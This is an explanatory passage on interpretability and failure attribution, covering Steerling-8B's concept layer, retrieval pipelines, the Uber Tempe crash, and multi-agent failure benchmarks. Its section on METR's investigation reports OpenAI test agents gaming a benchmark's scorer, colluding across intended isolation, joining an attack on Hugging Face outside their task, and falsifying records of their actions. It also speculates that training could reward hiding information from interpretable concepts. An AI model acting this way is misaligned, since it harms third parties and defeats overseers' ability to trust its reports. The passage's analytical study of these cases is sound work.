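Guide Labs automated the labelling because a trillion tokens are too many to label by hand. A language model wrote about 14 million different descriptive tags for 44 million short passages. The team grouped these tags into 80,000 clusters with k-means and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left over 33,000 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". A few extra labels for matters such as tone bring the total to 33,732.

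A smaller model then used the library to label about 11 billion passages. These labels are rough. On passages kept out of training, a language model rated their relevance at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. The labels also apply to whole passages, so Steerling-8B has to learn which words express a concept.

### The output score as a sum

An ordinary language model's last layer produces a vector $h$, and multiplying it by a vector $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ gives that token's score. Steerling-8B has a concept layer between these two steps, which splits $h$ into three parts:

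$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of labelled concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is its direction. The second sum combines the strengths and directions of 101,196 unlabelled concepts in the same way. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts miss. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts for each token.

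In this invented example, the model has to complete "The club needed a late", and the candidates are "goal", with vector (3, −1), and "loan", with vector (1, 2). The vector $h$ is (1.5, 0.6).

| Part of $h$ | Vector | Score for "goal" | Score for "loan" | Lead of "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (labelled) | 0.9 × (1, 0) | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Finance (labelled) | 0.2 × (0, 1) | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
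| Unlabelled concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Residual | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | (1.5, 0.6) | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The contributions add up exactly. Removing the football part lowers the score for "goal" by 2.7, provided the residual stays fixed. If the program recalculated the residual, the residual would grow to offset the removal.

The last column is more useful for explaining the choice of word, because that choice depends on the difference between the scores. The unlabelled concept adds to the score for "goal" but adds more to the score for "loan". The residual supplies about a tenth of the score for "goal" but more than two fifths of its lead over "loan".

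### Making a missing word familiar

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore random tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token. It was therefore trained on many texts with missing words, whereas most models have never seen inputs with gaps like those that LIME and the deletion tests create. To generate text, Steerling-8B starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in.

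The mask token therefore makes a good baseline for feature attribution. A user can mask a word in the prompt and see how the output score changes. The problem with OR remains when either of two words is enough for the answer.

Guide Labs instead uses integrated gradients, with the mask token's vector as the baseline. Training includes only the two ends of the line from this baseline to the word's vector, although Madsen and colleagues describe the points along it as states the model was trained on. A vector halfway between "mask" and "goal" is as far outside Steerling-8B's training inputs as a half-deleted word would be for any other model.

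### What the concept layer costs

The concept layer accounts for about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters. To measure its effect on performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, using both diffusion and the usual left-to-right method. They chose four compute budgets for each kind of model, varied the model's size within each budget, and fitted curves to the prediction errors. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale.

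The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" of compute suggests. The compute budgets for the small concept models differ by a factor of 31, and those for the models without concepts by a factor of 17. The range is much wider only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets and has no counterpart without a concept layer. The smallest models also distort the trend, because the layer makes up 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone. This puts that model at a disadvantage and makes concept models seem to improve faster as they grow. The best of the fitted curves predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, but its actual error was 2.72.

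Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while the six averaged 57.8. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but was well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3). After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 per cent on another set of benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of the five models it was compared with. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much the layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in data, training and compute.

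### Whether the labels make sense

In the first stage of the study of human understanding, nine people saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the labels, and tried to name each concept. They judged that 55 per cent of the lists they rated formed a recognizable concept and 17 per cent were incoherent. In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 or less for labels borrowed from related concepts.

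This is good evidence that the labels describe the clusters of text they came from. It doesn't test Steerling-8B, because the word lists came from the labelled passages rather than from the trained model. To test Steerling-8B itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare each label with the tokens that the concept's direction promotes most. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that the tokens mostly represent the concept.

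A second check tested whether the model detects the right concepts in a passage, and gave an error of 0.002. This is weak evidence that it does, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any passage. If about eight are present, as the labelling model's output suggests, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have an error of about 0.002.

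### What passes through the unlabelled parts

The paper's main measure of how much the concepts explain is their share of the output score, which is 87.6 per cent, or 89.3 per cent after instruction training. The share includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, and the total effects of the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual are each counted as positive. In the example above, the figure for "goal" would be 90 per cent, although the labelled concepts supply only 64 per cent. Madsen and colleagues do not give a separate figure for labelled concepts, so the headline result does not show how much of Steerling-8B's output has an explanation in words.

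Some of the unlabelled concepts have a clear meaning. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. But someone has to find and name them after training, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the design was meant to avoid that kind of work.

The residual is a more basic problem. With it included, the concept layer's output is identical to its input, according to an appendix to the technical paper, so deleting the layer from the finished model would leave its ordinary answers unchanged. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* nevertheless claims that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Any language model's last vector can be split exactly into components along any set of directions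 plus a residual that absorbs the error. The error nodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs serve the same purpose as this residual.

Steerling-8B is set apart by its training, which penalized mismatches with the labels and randomly dropped parts of the residual so that the model would rely on it less. The researchers also tried removing the residual from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, that model scored about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent with the residual and 25 per cent for guessing. A strict bottleneck was possible, but they judged the loss of performance too high. They did not compare the concept layer with a sparse autoencoder fitted to an otherwise identical ordinary model, so it is unclear how much the special training improves on the post-hoc approach.

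Leakage through the labelled concepts is also possible. During the main training run, the model often received the true labels in place of its own concept strengths, which limits leakage. Guide Labs reduced this substitution to zero in the next stage because no labels are available when the model is in use. A separate penalty discourages overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts, but the measured overlap rose from 1.5 to 2.9 during instruction training. Even with zero overlap, a "football" concept could also carry information about gender, and none of the paper's four measures tests for that directly.

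### How the concepts were computed

The sum starts at the concept layer, after all 32 layers of the network. It can show that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not why the football concept was active. The network may even have computed "goal" first and activated the football concept only because that word was coming. If such a model were asked to add 36 and 59, the sum might attribute "95" to a concept for arithmetic, which would not explain why the model answered 95 rather than 94. A sum of this kind would not show the two paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition.

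A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* raises a related worry, that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This objection is too strong as stated, because the concepts do affect the output score at the final step. It is more plausible for the earlier layers, where a steering experiment gives some evidence for it. The researchers added a concept's direction to the activity of those layers and checked whether the model wrote about the concept. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers added their directions. Such failures should have been rare if the earlier layers had already been using these directions as their own units of computation.

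Further training aimed at steering raised the average score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version of the model.

### Outside checks and larger models

Guide Labs made all of these measurements itself, often with a language model as the judge. Classmethod ran the released model on its own hardware as a demonstration, but did not replicate the measurements. Guide Labs released the software without training code, which makes the scaling experiments hard to repeat. Outsiders can still test the finished model by measuring the labelled concepts' share of the output, or by replacing the concept strengths with ones and zeros and checking how much worse the predictions become. Much worse predictions would suggest that the exact strengths carry information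 the labels leave out, though some of it could be legitimate information about how strongly a concept applies.

Madsen and colleagues think their results make an interpretable frontier model feasible. Encouragingly, the same library would take up less than 1 per cent of the parameters in a model that large. But a larger model may also do more of its computation before the concept layer, and the sum does not explain that computation. The last stage of Steerling-8B's training taught it to imitate example answers. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, which could reward them for putting useful information into the residual or into concepts with harmless-sounding names. The experiments do not test either possibility.

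## Systems built from many models and programs

Companies often use a language model as one part of a compound system, in which several models, programs and data stores pass results to one another. A bank's customer assistant, for example, may search the bank's website, give the most relevant page to a language model and send the customer the model's reply. Someone could explain each part correctly and still not know why the assistant gave its answer.

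### A search program and a language model

Suppose a customer asks, "Is there a fee to repay a fixed loan early?" The search program scores each page by the words it shares with the question. "Fixed" is worth 3 points, "repay" and "early" 2 each, and "fee" 1. The page on fixed-rate loans uses "settle" instead of "repay", so it scores 6. The page on variable-rate loans lacks the word "fixed" and scores 5. The language model therefore receives the fixed-rate page and answers that there is a fee.

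An attribution for this answer might highlight the sentence "The fee for early settlement is 2 per cent". The customer can then check that sentence, but the attribution does not show why the model received that page. The table gives invented probabilities that the assistant will answer "yes" after someone deletes one word of the question.

| Word deleted | Same page kept | Search run again |
|---|---|---|
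| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "fixed" | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| "fee" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "repay" | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "early" | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the page stays the same, "fixed" is the least important of the four words. If the search runs again, it is the most important, because without it the variable-rate page wins by 5 points to 3. Let $r(q)$ be the page that the search program returns for question $q$, and let $g$ be the probability that the language model answers "yes". Deleting a word turns $q$ into $q'$ and changes the probability by

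$$\bigl[g(q, r(q)) - g(q', r(q))\bigr] + \bigl[g(q', r(q)) - g(q', r(q'))\bigr].$$

An explanation of the language model alone measures the first bracket, which is only 0.01 for "fixed". It does not measure the second bracket, which is 0.89. An explanation of the search program would not give that figure either. It would show that "fixed" put one page ahead of the other, but the effect on the answer depends on how the pages differ. If both kinds of loan had the same fee, that effect would be close to zero.

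Gradient methods cannot connect the two parts, because a very small change in the scores leaves the same page on top. LIME and Kernel SHAP can treat the whole assistant as one model and would show that "fixed" matters. But to correct a wrong answer, a developer has to know which part failed. The search program may have returned an outdated page, or the language model may have misread the right one.

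When a system that combines a search program with a language model gives a wrong answer, the developer can investigate which part failed by giving the language model the right page. If the answer is then correct, the search program was at fault. If it is still wrong, the language model has a fault, but the search program may have one too. When both parts fail, repairing only one may still leave the answer wrong.

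### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the car's driving software and had a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did in the six seconds before the impact.

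The car had radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software used their readings to label each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the label and from its tracking history, the record of where the object had been, and planned the car's movements accordingly. Three rules in the design affected what happened next:

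- When an object's label changed, the software no longer used its tracking history.
- The software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and usually expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.
- If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software held back for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over.

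| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
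| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, the hardest braking the design allowed could not prevent the collision. The software therefore sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

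A rough calculation from the recorded speeds indicates that the crash depended on both the late prediction and the braking rules. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the braking limits. A correct prediction then would have left just enough room to stop and would not have triggered the delay. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres away. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have prevented the collision or made it much less severe, but the design did not allow it.

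The software recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip. Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. This makes sense if the operator is watching the road, but the software did not alert her when the delay began, and she had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

The investigators worked out this sequence from the recorded data, a playback of the sensor readings, video and information about the design. A saliency map might have shown which parts of a sensor reading made the woman look like a vehicle, which could help improve the labelling. But it could not have shown that a new label discarded her tracking history or that the car waited a second before responding, because both came from rules that applied after the labelling. Uber later changed the software to keep the tracking history when a label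 changes and to brake as hard as the design allows even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing causes. The sequence of labels explains why the software did not stop the car, but investigators had to study the company to learn why Uber relied on one person to catch the software's mistakes and why it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

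### Which agent failed, and at which step

A team of language-model agents can fail in a similar way. If one agent plans the work, another searches the web and a third writes the answer, a mistake in the search may not become visible until the answer is written. The agents' logs are easier to read than sensor data because they are in ordinary language, but no design document specifies how each agent will respond to the others.

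Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark called Who&When to test whether a program can find the mistake. It has 184 failure logs from 127 systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files and other tools. The program has to name the agent and the step responsible. Let $\tau$ be the original run, let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$. The mistakes whose correction would lead to success are

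$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\},$$

and the right answer is the earliest one.

The result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would correct every later mistake as well, so a harmless slip at the start could count as the cause. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by letting the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. But if two separate mistakes are each enough to cause failure, the run still fails when either one is corrected, and $C(\tau)$ is empty.

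Three experts chose the answers by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first choices, and they settled these cases by discussion. Some of a program's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the experts.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over four conditions: automatically built and hand-built teams, each with and without the correct answer to the original question.

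| Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |

The paper's headline figures of 53.5 and 14.2 per cent thus come from different methods, and the method that was best at naming the agent did worse than chance at naming the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. They were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as making decisive mistakes most often, which may be enough for a developer deciding what to improve first.

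*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure is a coarser measure than accuracy in identifying the step. An agent may act dozens of times, so a program can identify the right agent but the wrong action.

### Following an error through the log

Later methods try to trace how information moved between steps before deciding where the error began. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model build a graph that links each step to the later steps that used its results. The model then marks suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and which later steps repeated or corrected them. Finally, it chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the task succeed.

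In one Who&When log, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer*, the tenth film in the table, and used the film below it. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The graph links these three steps, and comparing the table with its later use shows that the error began at step 16.

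The table compares this method, DeFA, with two of the original methods, all using the same newer language model, GLM-5.2. It also includes results on 300 text logs from a later benchmark, Who&When Pro. All figures are accuracy percentages.

| Benchmark | Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| Who&When | Repeated halving | 54.9 | 31.5 |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 |
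| Who&When Pro | Whole log at once | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Who&When Pro | Repeated halving | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 85.4 | 80.3 |

These results are Deng and colleagues' own. They pooled all the Who&When logs instead of averaging the results for the two kinds of team, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. With each of three language models, DeFA found the right step 7.6 to 9.8 percentage points more often than the best of seven other methods. The seven did not include Liao and colleagues' method, which also looks for agents stuck in unproductive loops, so it is unclear whether that method or DeFA is better. Liao and colleagues report gains of 3.45 and 4.40 points over the previous best results on the two kinds of team.

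Both methods use a language model to judge whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning the team to check. Deng and colleagues cite other methods that change a step and rerun the team. Rerunning gives more direct evidence but takes more computation, and a website or another agent may respond differently the second time.

Who&When Pro reduces the uncertainty about which step caused a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The full collection has 12,326 such failures. Inserted errors may, however, be easier to notice than natural ones. A method that reads the whole log at once found the right step in 69.7 per cent of the Pro logs and only 17.9 per cent of the original ones. Cleaner labels and different tasks could each account for some of that gap.

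Finding the step also does not explain what went wrong. On the Pro logs, DeFA chose the correct category of error, such as a hallucination or a wrongly used tool, only 41.0 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests this part of the explanation more directly by asking for the reason for each failure and the action that the agent should have taken. Language models grade the answers against human ones. Three graders ranked the tested models in much the same order, but this agreement does not show that their grades were right.

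Deng and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful by giving them to Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from past runs into instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the program's usual analysis. This test does not depend on anyone's opinion of where the original mistake was, but a diagnosis could lead to better instructions without identifying the true cause.

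### Reconstructing the motives of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

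The investigators had these messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, sorted the messages by purpose and compared them with what the agents wrote to themselves at the time. To check for gaps, they searched the transcripts for 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimate that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message-board activity, although some transcripts were incomplete.

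METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. The Decoder had reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Some of the best evidence for METR's conclusion is that the agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers. They believed the scoring program would also check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so copying more answers would not have solved their problem.

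That belief was false because OpenAI had not turned on such a check. The agents seem to have got the idea from a paper about the benchmark. An attribution method applied to the agents' original instructions could have missed the belief, since it arose during the work and then passed from one agent to another.

The benchmark also gave many agents impossible tasks. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require. These agents had a shared reason to look for ways to cheat and to help one another. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group, and that they were generally inclined to help other agents.

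Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision. Some evidence suggests that the agents' reasoning was fairly candid here. At least 20 per cent of the agents considered falsifying the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their chains of thought. Their messages and actions also fit the reasons they wrote down. The agents could still have been influenced by something they did not mention.

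### What the investigation could not establish

The records were not fully reliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and agents had exchanged some messages elsewhere.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, with many containing millions of tokens. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis, which took about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent missed a large part of the data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

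These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. This tendency could bias accounts of motives more than accounts of who did what. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, where it made up about 5 per cent of the agents. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but said they might have missed it.

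The other 95 per cent came from a research model that OpenAI had shut down after the incident, so METR could not run it. Giving the same model only solvable tasks would show whether its agents still cheated. The impossible tasks are a well-supported explanation, but without that test nobody knows how many agents would have joined the attack if all the tasks had been solvable. In the Sokoban study, by contrast, the researchers could change the agent's plan and watch its route change.

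The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour. One researcher mentioned that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers. The investigators did not pursue this possibility. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including how the agents' motives arose from training. The July transcripts alone are not enough to establish this, just as the car's recordings were not enough to explain Uber's approach to safety.

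OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR stands by its findings, but admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

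### Proposals for explaining a whole pipeline

Some researchers want developers to plan for explanations from the start instead of reconstructing events afterwards. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes explaining six things: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and how the explanation reaches its user. The paper lists 112 questions that users might ask, and its survey of existing software found important gaps in what that software can answer.

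This would help with some problems that attribution leaves out. A clinician could ask which features affected a prediction, where the data came from, and how well the model performs on patients like hers. But the proposal covers how a model is made and used, whereas the Tempe car depended on rules that connected one component's output to the next. A compound system would also need records of what each component received and returned, which rule selected the next step, and which version of each component was running.

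Paterakis and colleagues suggest that an agent based on a language model could collect the technical results and explain them in language suited to each user. The agent could also make mistakes. One way to test it would be to insert errors deliberately, as in Who&When Pro. A developer could remove a group of patients from the training data or swap two columns, then check whether users who relied on the agent's explanations found the fault more often than users who had only the logs.

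### What the US guidance for banks covers

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which advised banks on how to build, test and monitor their models. A bulletin from one of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), confirms that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives only one reason, that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

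The consultancy Patomak notes in its summary, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, that other AI models remain covered. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and the OCC says it will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. An opinion article in American Banker complains that bankers must now work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI. In April, the regulators said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

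The guidance also excludes fixed rules and software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips, boosted trees to estimate their risk of default, and a fixed rule to refuse anyone whose stated income differs from the payslip by more than 10 per cent. The guidance would cover the boosted trees but apparently not the language model or the fixed rule. If the language model misread a payslip and the rule then refused the applicant, the bank could follow the guidance and still not discover the misreading. The bank would need to discover it to tell the applicant accurately why she was refused, because the new guidance does not change the notice requirements in Regulation B.
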